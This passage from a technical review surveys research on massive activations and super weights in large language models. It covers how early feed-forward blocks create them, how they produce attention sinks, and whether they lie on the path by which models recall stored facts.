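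The gating channel therefore corresponds to one large entry of s in the quadratic account. The three groups agree that an early feed-forward block creates the massive activations from a particular direction in its input, that this direction is the same for every prompt, and that later layers receive the result. They differ mainly in whether they describe the trigger as a direction, a set of large gains or a single channel.

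### The weights responsible

In the gated block, unit i contributes D_ki × SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x) to channel k. This contribution can be enormous if g_i and u_i both align with x and D_ki is large. Two groups independently found the responsible weights, each looking at a different part of this product.

Oh and colleagues fed a model its start token, found the intermediate units in the step-up block with the largest values, and called the gate and up vectors of those units "massive weights". In Llama-3-8B, the vectors of the top five units contain about 41,000 numbers, or 0.0005% of the model's weights.

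Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, identified individual weights in the down matrix. They looked for a layer where one intermediate unit and one output channel both spiked, and they call the weight D_ki that connects the two a super weight. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights.

The two searches agree closely. In the four models below, the unit that Oh and colleagues rank first is also one to which Yu and colleagues trace a super weight, in the same layer:

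| Model | Layer | Intermediate unit | Channels its super weights feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 7890 | 2533 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4 | 7678 | 4743 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 7310 | 2070 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 808 | 525, 1113 and 1693 |

The channels listed for the LLaMA2 models and Mistral-7B were already known to contain massive activations. Mao and colleagues, who used a third method, also found unit 7890 in LLaMA2-7B. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning, they found units 2427 and 198, the two that Oh and colleagues rank highest in Llama-3-8B, so later training apparently leaves this mechanism in place.

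Size alone does not make a weight a super weight. Yu and colleagues note that some other weights in Llama-7B are larger than the super weight. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed weights chosen only for their size in five models and saw no measurable effect.

### What happens without them

Yu and colleagues set a single super weight in Llama-7B to zero, which reduced the model's massive activation by 75%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and mean accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, compared with about 29% for guessing. Removing 7,000 other very large weights lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

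Oh and colleagues set the massive weights of the top five units to zero in three Llama models:

| Model | Mean accuracy before | Massive weights removed | Only massive weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these five tests. For the last column, Oh and colleagues did the reverse and removed every gate and up vector in the step-up block except the top five. This removed thousands of times as many weights, but Llama-3-8B lost only two percentage points. Besides producing massive activations, its step-up block seems to do little that these tests depend on.

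Some models are less fragile. In Gemma-2, Oh and colleagues removed all the gate and up vectors from the corresponding layer without a noticeable loss. Phi-3-medium also withstood the removal much better than the smaller Phi-3-mini.

The missing massive activation accounts for only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B but restored the massive activation by hand, mean accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of the loss. A super weight acts on every token, so removing it also alters the same channel at ordinary tokens. The 42% figure is rough. On two of the seven tests, the reported score after the repair matches the original score to two decimal places, which is odd because the other five recovered only partly.

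### Did the damage single out facts?

None of these experiments tested factual recall separately. Some of the tests, such as ARC and SciQ, use science questions that require stored knowledge, but the model must also understand the question. Performance also dropped on tasks that depend much less on facts. Llama-7B's score on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, fell from 73.5% to 0.5% without its super weight.

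A model can lose an answer without any specific damage to its knowledge, as one of Yu and colleagues' examples shows. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9%. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. A model in this state would probably fail to continue "The city of Krasnodar is in" with "Russia", but it would fail at most other sentences too. Super weights resemble the transistors in Jonas and Kording's experiment that all three video games needed.

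One result hints that a model can keep knowledge after losing the ability to predict text. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. But its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model kept nearly three quarters of its advantage over chance. The test is lenient, because the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than three wrong ones. Even so, it could hardly have scored 60.5% if the super weights had held most of the knowledge that the questions require. The smaller OLMo-1B, however, fell from 60.7% to 27.0%, close to guessing.

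Subramanian and colleagues also tried to teach OLMo-1B the science questions by training only its largest weights. Accuracy dropped to about 25%, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same down matrices, accuracy rose to 64.2%. The rest of the network seems to depend on the current values of the largest weights, which makes those weights poorly suited to storing new knowledge.

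## What do massive activations do for the model?

To test whether the LLaMA2 models need their massive activations, Sun and colleagues ran each model up to the layer where these activations first appear, overwrote those few numbers, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and mean accuracy on five tests of reading, common sense and science.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity |
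|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% | 5.47 | 71.94% | 4.88 |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | infinite | 37.50% | 5,729 |
| Set to their average | 68.94% | 5.47 | 71.92% | 4.88 |

Guessing would score about 40%, so the models did no better than chance once their massive activations were set to zero. When Sun and colleagues instead zeroed the same number of activations with magnitudes close to the median, performance did not drop.

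### A constant that later layers rely on

The averages came from 100 sequences of general text, so they contained no information about the test questions. Replacing the actual values with these averages lowered scores by at most 0.02 percentage points. The models therefore made no real use of the small differences in massive activations between prompts. A value that can be the same for every prompt cannot carry the information needed to distinguish Krasnodar from Paris, but the models still need it to be present. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to a bias term, such as the b in y = Wx + b, which a layer adds whatever its input x is.

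The collapse after zeroing is limited evidence of what massive activations do. Zeroing changes a massive activation far more than an ordinary one, so the comparison with ordinary activations shows only that a few small changes are harmless. The later layers received the constant throughout training, so it isn't surprising that they fail without it. Zeroing also can't have erased much useful information about the prompt, because replacing the massive activations with their averages erased the same information and did no harm.

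Image models allow a stricter test, because some of them have tokens with no content of their own. One version of DINOv2, an image transformer, adds four blank tokens called registers to every image. In the largest model of this version, the massive activations appear in only one register. Sun and colleagues replaced every channel of every register, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in three smaller ones. In these models, a register's entire hidden state can be constant, not just its largest entries.

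### How massive activations create an attention sink

Massive activations affect the rest of the text through attention, because the tokens that have them are usually attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. High attention alone does not make a token a sink, because a token may also receive it for being important.

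Sinks are very common. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. They found sinks in 92% of the heads in LLaMA2-7B and 99% of those in LLaMA3-8B. When the input was random tokens, the figures were still 90% and 91%, so sinks hardly depend on what a text means.

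The normalisation at the start of each attention block explains how a massive activation can lead to a sink. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose that the other 4,094 channels of the same token each hold 0.2, and leave out the learned gains. Then

RMS(h) = √((2,557² + 1,507² + 4,094 × 0.2²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.4

Dividing by 46.4 turns the two massive activations into about 55 and −32, and 0.2 into about 0.004. At an ordinary token, where every channel holds 0.2, each value would become 1. The spike token's own content is therefore about 230 times smaller than an ordinary token's when it reaches the attention block.

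(The calculation requires both values to be at the same token, and they are. Their signs differ, so they belong to different channels, because each channel's massive activations always have the same sign. If LLaMA2-7B has another spike token in the text, that token has smaller values in both channels. The second-largest value must then be at the same token as the largest.)

With nearly everything else close to zero, the key that a head computes from this vector is roughly

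key ≈ 55 × a − 32 × b

where a and b are the rows of the head's key matrix that belong to the two channels. Those rows are weights and don't change from prompt to prompt, so the key hardly changes either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the space available to a head, which has 128 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B.

A constant key becomes a sink only if other tokens' queries match it. The score for a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as later tokens' queries, which is enough to give it the highest score. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that most scores for ordinary keys are negative from layer 3 onwards, while those for spike tokens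 are slightly positive. Softmax turns such a gap into a large difference in attention. If the first token of a ten-token prompt scores 1 and each of the other nine scores −4, the first token receives 94% of the attention.

This doesn't happen in every head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared a head that has a sink with one that doesn't. In the head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lay closer to the spike token's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In the other head, they lay about equally far from both. The spike token provides a fixed target, and each head's weights determine whether queries point towards it.

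Gu and colleagues also gave models a prompt that repeats a single token. In Llama and Mistral models, every copy then has the same hidden state, including the massive activations, so no copy stands out. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell to zero in these models. In GPT2-XL, which adds a different learned vector at each position, the share fell only from 77% to 62%.

The sink's value vector is nearly constant for the same reason as its key. To see what it contributes, Sun and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and separated the attention output at each token into the part from the spike tokens ("Summer" and the first full stop) and the part from all other tokens. The spike tokens' part was almost identical at every later token. It was also very similar across four other prompts, in early, middle and late layers. The attention block was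 in effect adding a fixed vector to each hidden state, although its design includes no such vector. Sun and colleagues call this an implicit bias.

### A way to switch a head off

When no token in the prompt is relevant to an attention head, the head can put its attention on a sink with a short value vector.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has a long value vector and the start token has the shortest of all, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

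In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) observed similar switching in GPT-2's induction heads. These heads help the model continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token the last time it appeared. On ordinary text, they attended mostly to the start token. When Li gave the model the same random sequence twice, the heads put 84% to 93% of their attention on the matching positions during the second copy.

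If sinks exist because attention weights must add up to 1, they should disappear without that constraint. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which computes each token's weight independently and lets the total vary, and found no sinks.

It is less clear whether a head only needs somewhere to put spare attention. When Sun and colleagues gave each head in a small GPT-2 an extra key and value, learned in training and then used on every prompt, the model developed no massive activations. It did develop them when the extra key and value were both fixed at zero, and when it instead added a learned constant to each head's output. Similarly, each head in OpenAI's GPT OSS models has a learned score that can absorb attention without contributing any value. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in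 LLMs*, still found massive activations and sinks in these models. They suspect that GPT OSS needs the first token because its learned score can't add a bias to the output.

Massive activations may also help heads reduce their output depending on the context. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models in which each head had a gate that could reduce its output. When the model computed the gate from the current hidden state, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 186 and the share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 6%. When the gate was a learned constant, the figures were 1,884 and 41%. A gate that only reduces output can't add a bias, but it still greatly reduced the massive activations when it could respond to the context.

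The extra key that worked in GPT-2 has this property too, because its score depends on the current token's query. An extra key of zero always scores 0, and the learned score in GPT OSS is the same for every query. So the replacements that worked all let the current hidden state determine how far a head switches off. An ordinary sink does the same, because the attention its constant key receives can change with each token's query.

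### A limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. Attention makes each token's hidden state more like an average of the hidden states before it. If a network did nothing else, its tokens would become more alike with each layer until the model could no longer tell them apart. Real transformers also keep the original hidden state and apply feed-forward blocks, which slows the process.

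They measure mixing by how much a small change to token i at the input can alter token j after L layers, and derive an upper limit:

influence of i on j ≤ C^L × (sum over all paths from i to j of ā_1 × ā_2 × … × ā_L)

C is the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a change. A path is a chain of tokens through which the change can travel, one step per layer. Each ā is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads, plus a term for the hidden state that a token keeps. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although a real change to the input would alter them too. Suppose a change travels from "Krasnodar" to "is" and then to "in". If a head gives 95% of its attention to the first token at both steps, at most 5% is left for each step of this path, and the product of the two weights is at most 0.0025.

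To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens' hidden states. The change spread much further when they left out the start token, which is normally the sink. But leaving out the start token may cause problems besides extra mixing in a model that always had one in training. In small models that they trained with a start token always in first place, leaving it out eliminated the sinks and raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900.

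If the argument is right, larger models should also have more sinks, because they have more layers and so more mixing. In three Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave the start token at least 80% of their attention. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion weights, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Gu and colleagues compared five model families using their 30% threshold and saw a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

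Studies disagree about whether training on longer texts produces more sinks. It should, because longer texts give each token more to mix with. Barbero and colleagues found this effect in models with about 120 million weights. Models trained on stretches of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer stretches developed many more. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights and found little change, with sinks in 42% of heads at a maximum length of 256 tokens and 46% at 4,096. These results are compatible if the effect levels off at short lengths.

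When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model to predict only tokens from position 1,024 onwards, the share of heads with sinks fell to 13%. When they started from position 2,048 with the same maximum length, it fell to 1.2%. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that sinks prevent too much mixing, because a model that always works with long contexts should be at the greatest risk of it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough to predict the next one.

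*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, by taking attention that would otherwise go to them, and that massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens. The normalisation example shows how massive activations could do this. If a token's content reaches the attention block at 0.004 instead of 1, attending to that token copies almost none of its content. In one experiment, removing the sink's value vector restored the sinks even with the massive activations fully suppressed. A sink may therefore depend on a massive activation partly because the activation keeps the sink's content out of the other tokens.

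### Compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that massive activations also compress a model's representations. They put the hidden states of all tokens at a layer into a matrix, with one row per token, and compute its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on. The square of each singular value shows how much of the matrix's total squared length lies in one of a set of perpendicular directions. They then calculate the entropy of these shares:

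H = −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …), where p_j = σ_j² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

The entropy of the hidden states is high when they spread over many directions and close to zero when one direction dominates. In many language models, it drops sharply in the middle layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a massive activation is enough to cause this. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others line up with the first. Then

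σ_1² ≥ M + αR, and so p_1 ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

In the earlier example, M is about 8.8 million. If nine other tokens each have a value of 0.2 in every channel, R is about 1,500, and the largest direction accounts for at least 99.98% of the total even when α is zero.

They tested the prediction in LLaMA3-8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The token's hidden state then stayed at most twice as long as the others, entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the massive activations develop in more than one stage, and they had to intervene at every stage to eliminate the compression. In Gemma 7B, a similar result arises because the hidden states start out long and the network shortens all of them except the first token's.

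Compression in this sense is weak evidence about the other tokens, however. The theorem holds even if their hidden states are as varied as ever, because the first token's hidden state is long enough to dominate the matrix by itself. In practice αR was small compared with M, so the fall in entropy came almost entirely from the first token's row. Each block also normalises every token separately, so the length of the first token's hidden state doesn't reduce the information about Krasnodar that a block receives from the city's own tokens.

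The evidence that compression is useful is also indirect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of different layers. The classifiers worked best on layers between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where entropy is low, but predictions of the next word kept improving up to the last layer. Middle layers may suit classifiers for reasons other than compression. For example, their hidden states may already represent the meaning of the text but not yet be narrowed down to a prediction of the next word.

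### Resistance to small changes

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Their theory concerns networks built from units that are off when w · x + b is negative and on when it is positive, where x is the unit's input, w its weights and b its bias. The boundary between the two states is a flat surface, and the distance from x to it is

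distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

A large entry in x usually increases this distance. Suppose that x has 4,096 entries of 0.2 with random signs, b is zero, and every weight is 1/64, so w has length 1. The typical distance is about 0.2. If one entry is 2,000 instead, the distance is about 31, so a small change to x is very unlikely to switch the unit on or off.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the idea by zeroing the four or six largest activations in three small models: an image classifier, a GPT trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia-160M. They then altered the input slightly in ways designed to change the model's predictions, and measured how many predictions stayed the same. They also counted the boundaries that passed close to the data.

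| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Shakespeare GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
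| | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The theory predicts the increase in nearby boundaries. The loss of stability is harder to interpret because accuracy also fell, by more than half in the Shakespeare model. A badly damaged model might change its predictions easily regardless of what its massive activations had been doing.

The account also fits some models much better than others. In the GPT and Pythia models that Fahradyan and colleagues examined, the large values appear at every token, which makes them closer to outlier features. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at only one or two tokens, so they could keep the first token far from any boundary but would not directly do the same for "Krasnodar" or "in". The theory also leaves out attention and normalisation, through which massive activations affect the other tokens in a Llama model.

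### Do massive activations cause attention sinks?

If the main purpose of massive activations is to create sinks, removing them should remove the sinks. Li tested this in three models by setting the three channels with the largest activations to zero or to their median at every layer. The table shows the average share of attention on the start token and the loss (the logarithm of perplexity).

| Model | Attention to the start token | Loss |
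|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.7% → 55.0% | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64.0% → 71.3% | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% → 4.9% | 3.2 → 14.1 |

Doing the same to three random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B, the sink almost disappeared. Each token's attention to itself and to the token before it hardly changed, and the attention that had gone to the sink spread thinly over the rest of the text. Li also estimated how much a head could temporarily amplify differences between tokens if the model applied the head's attention pattern repeatedly. This figure rose from 1.4 to 7.4, close to the value for randomly shuffled attention patterns. Sinks normally keep this amplification low, which somewhat supports the idea that they control how information spreads between tokens.

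GPT-2 and Pythia-410M failed just as clearly at predicting text, but they still had attention sinks. The loss of sinks can't explain the damage in these two models, so the channels must do something else as well. They may matter at ordinary tokens. Li changed the channels at every token, whereas Sun and colleagues overwrote only the massive activations, and GPT-2 models can have channels that are large throughout a text.

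Li attributes the difference between the models to their design. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and encodes position entirely by rotating queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia use the older LayerNorm. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only one model of the first kind and eight text sequences. The result for Llama-3-8B is better supported, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also eliminated its sinks, using a different method. The two studies disagree about Pythia-410M. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues capped the first token's largest values, the model's sinks generally weakened, though this effect was less predictable than the rise in entropy. Li changed only three channels, and others may have been large enough to maintain the sink.

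Even in Llama-style models, larger massive activations don't mean more sinks. Weight decay keeps a model's weights small during training. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model without it, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 34%. Normalisation explains why the extra size doesn't help. If the values in the worked example doubled to 5,114 and −3,014, normalisation would still reduce them to 55 and −32 before they reached the attention block. The token's other channels, already close to zero, would only shrink from 0.004 to 0.002.

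Sinks can also form in models that never develop massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one model with extra normalisation of each block's output and of the queries and keys. Its largest activation was only 92, but 42% of its heads had sinks. In another model, they replaced normalisation with a function that limits each channel separately. Its largest activation was 153, and 61% of its heads had sinks, more than in the standard model. The first token was still the sink, so its key must have become distinctive in some other way. LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, collapses without its massive activations because its later layers learned to work with them.

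## Do massive activations lie on the path by which facts are recalled?

A model that loses its massive activations fails at almost every task, so its failure to recall facts is weak evidence that recall depends on them specifically. A better approach is to compare the tokens and layers where a model looks up a fact with those where massive activations appear. Most of what researchers know about where models look up facts comes from two experiments, causal tracing and attention knockout.

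### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method that Hase and colleagues later applied to the Space Needle. It takes three runs: a normal one, one with noise added to the subject (here "Krasnodar"), and a second noisy one in which a single hidden state, at one token and one layer, gets back its value from the normal run. The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability that it brings back:

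indirect effect = P(Russia, with noise and one state restored) − P(Russia, with noise)

They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state helped most at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model predicts from that token. The second effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15.

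To find out which blocks were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring blocks at a time, since restoring one block alone had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention blocks only 1.6. At the prompt's last token, attention mattered more, recovering about 8 points around layer 32.

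Meng and colleagues also restored hidden states while keeping the feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token noisy. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states from higher layers kept it. Keeping the attention blocks noisy instead made no such difference. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in the subject's name and add what the model has stored about the subject, and that attention in higher layers later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

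Causal tracing detects only values that depend on the subject, so it can miss massive activations that the model needs for recall. In "The city of Krasnodar is in", noise at "Krasnodar" can't affect "The", because tokens can't attend to later ones. The hidden state of "The", including its massive activations, is therefore identical in all three runs. Restoring it doesn't help recover the answer, even if the model could not answer without it.

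### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information then moves between tokens. Only attention can move it, so they blocked chosen connections by setting the attention scores for those connections to minus infinity in every head of several neighbouring layers. They tested about 1,200 facts in each of two models, blocking nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

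Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is in"), lowered the probability by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The last token apparently receives the relation first and information about the subject later.

Geva and colleagues also multiplied the hidden state of the subject's last token by the model's output matrix to find the highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the output of ten early feed-forward blocks at this token cut that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention blocks.

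At this point, the specific answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state. But for 68% of facts in GPT-2 XL and 77% in GPT-J, it ranked first in the output of at least one attention block at the last token. Attention therefore selects the answer as well as moving it. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, the weights of a single head linked the subject to the answer, so attention weights probably store some facts too.

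These results give the usual three-stage account of factual recall. First, early feed-forward blocks add many properties of Krasnodar to the last token of its name. Next, the relation "is in" reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention heads there then use the relation to pick out "Russia" from the properties at the city's name.

### How well does the account hold up?

Choe and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token again had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention blocks were also important. In the 1.5-billion-weight versions, these attention blocks had a larger effect than the feed-forward blocks.

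A second test contradicted the first. Choe and colleagues took the layers where the effect was most concentrated and kept either their attention or their feed-forward blocks in the noisy condition. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the effect fell by 8% with noisy attention and by 84% with noisy feed-forward blocks. In the DeepSeek model of the same size, the reductions were 0% and 84%. In a third test, they set the outputs of five neighbouring blocks to zero, and the results again pointed to early attention. They trust this test most because information can bypass a single damaged attention layer.

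Early attention could also matter because it combines the pieces of a name. A feed-forward block can't add anything about Krasnodar if it receives only the last piece. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reported a similar early attention effect in GPT-J, attributed it to the model recognising the name, and found in a further test that attention was not decisive for recall. But Choe and colleagues still saw the Qwen pattern with single-token names, which have no pieces to combine. It remains unclear what early attention contributes in these models, though all three tests concern the same location, the subject's last token in the early layers.

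There is also evidence from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which are known to have massive activations. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes simple classifiers trained to identify a token, and the tokens before it, from a hidden state in these models. It reports that accuracy fell sharply at the last token of a subject such as "Star Wars", as if the model had replaced the separate words with a representation of the films.

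The order of the later stages is less regular than the first experiments suggested. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, repeated attention knockout in several languages. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject still hurt recall mainly in later layers. But in EuroLLM, blocking its attention to the other tokens hurt recall at two points, early and late, so the relation did not strictly come first. Feed-forward blocks at the last token also helped produce the answer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, decoded the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. The relation was the top word at layer 16 in 43% of English prompts, and the answer emerged most often at layer 21.

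Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how early a model finishes its work at the subject. They took the subject's hidden state at one layer, used it in all later layers in place of the states that would normally follow, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. Averaged over 2,000 facts per model, this was about layer 5.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 9 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, counting the first layer as 1. For about 80% of the facts, they also found a second, deeper set of layers that could do the same work, so a fact is not tied to a single layer.

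Facts that appear in the prompt follow a different path from stored facts. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes an experiment with prompts such as "My dog's name is Pepper", followed by a question about the dog. Copying the hidden state of "dog" in the question between prompts with different names never changed the answer. Copying the hidden state of the name changed it completely, up to the late layers. So the subject's last token is central to recalling stored facts, but not to reading facts in the prompt.

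### The two paths compared

The table sets the stages of recall beside what massive activations are doing in a typical model.

| Stage of recall | Token | Layers | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds properties of the subject | Last token of the subject | Early to middle | A step-up block creates them, usually at the first token |
| The relation reaches the end of the prompt | Last token of the prompt | Early to middle | Nearly constant |
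| Attention selects the answer | Last token of the prompt, attending to the subject | Middle to upper | Nearly constant, while the first token attracts much of the attention |
| The model predicts the next word | Last token of the prompt | Final | Step-down blocks cancel them |

The layers with massive activations overlap closely with the layers involved in recalling facts. In Qwen3 8B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues locate the step-up block in layer 7 and the step-down blocks in layers 35 and 36. The subject's hidden state is ready by layer 9 on average, two layers after the massive activations appear. The massive activations are also present throughout the layers where attention selects the answer.

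This overlap means little by itself, because it involves different tokens. A feed-forward block handles each token separately, so what it adds at "The" can't change what it adds at "Krasnodar" in the same layer. Massive activations at the first token can affect recall only through attention, when the city's name or the last token of the prompt attends to the first token.

Geva and colleagues accidentally tested the second of these connections. They noticed that blocking attention to the first token substantially lowered the probability of the answer, whatever word it was, so they repeated the knockout experiment with attention to that token left intact. The largest loss in probability from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Part of the damage they had first attributed to missing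 facts came from blocking the first token.

But the first token did not supply the answers. When the last token could attend only to the first one, no attention block in either model produced the right answer as its top word. When it could attend only to itself, the right answer was still the top word for 33% of facts in GPT-2 XL and 25% in GPT-J, probably because other layers had already moved the information to the last token.

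Blocking attention to the first token probably does damage because softmax redistributes that attention to the other tokens. If the first token has 94% of a head's attention, blocking it multiplies the weight of every other token by about 17. The head then adds a large mixture of irrelevant information to the last token. This would harm other predictions as well as recall, but Geva and colleagues tested only the recall of facts.

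In some models, the subject itself or a token after it can be a spike token. Massive activations and fact recall can then involve the same tokens, so a more general argument is needed to separate them.

### The argument from constancy

That argument starts from the fact that massive activations hardly vary:

1. A model that completes "The city of Krasnodar is in" with "Russia" and "The city of Paris is in" with "France" must use some value that differs between the two prompts.
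2. The massive activations at the first token are the same in both.
3. Anything the model computes from those numbers alone is therefore also the same in both.
4. So those numbers can't determine which of the two facts the model recalls.

Information theory gives the same result. If M stands for the massive activations and S for the subject, the information that M carries about S can't exceed the entropy of M:

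I(M; S) ≤ H(M)

The entropy of a constant is zero, so M carries no information about S.

The second premise is exactly true for the first token when both prompts begin with the same one, since that token can attend only to itself. It is only approximately true for spike tokens after the subject. In "Krasnodar is old. It is in", the first full stop is a spike token in LLaMA2-7B, and its massive activations could in principle depend on the city.

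Small variations in massive activations might therefore carry information. Even the 5% variation in LLaMA2-7B's largest activation could distinguish at least a few possibilities. But the massive activations at a token mostly grow and shrink together, and normalisation removes this shared change. Replacing massive activations with their averages also left test scores almost unchanged, though none of those tests isolated factual recall. If the variations do carry information about the subject, the model makes very little use of it.

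A constant doesn't indicate which fact to recall, but it may still be necessary for recalling any fact. Massive activations could support recall by maintaining attention sinks, so that attention heads that have nothing relevant to add don't change the subject's hidden state.

Language models have difficulty recalling facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated the facts a model has stored from those it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, with two wordings in each direction (subject to object and object to subject).

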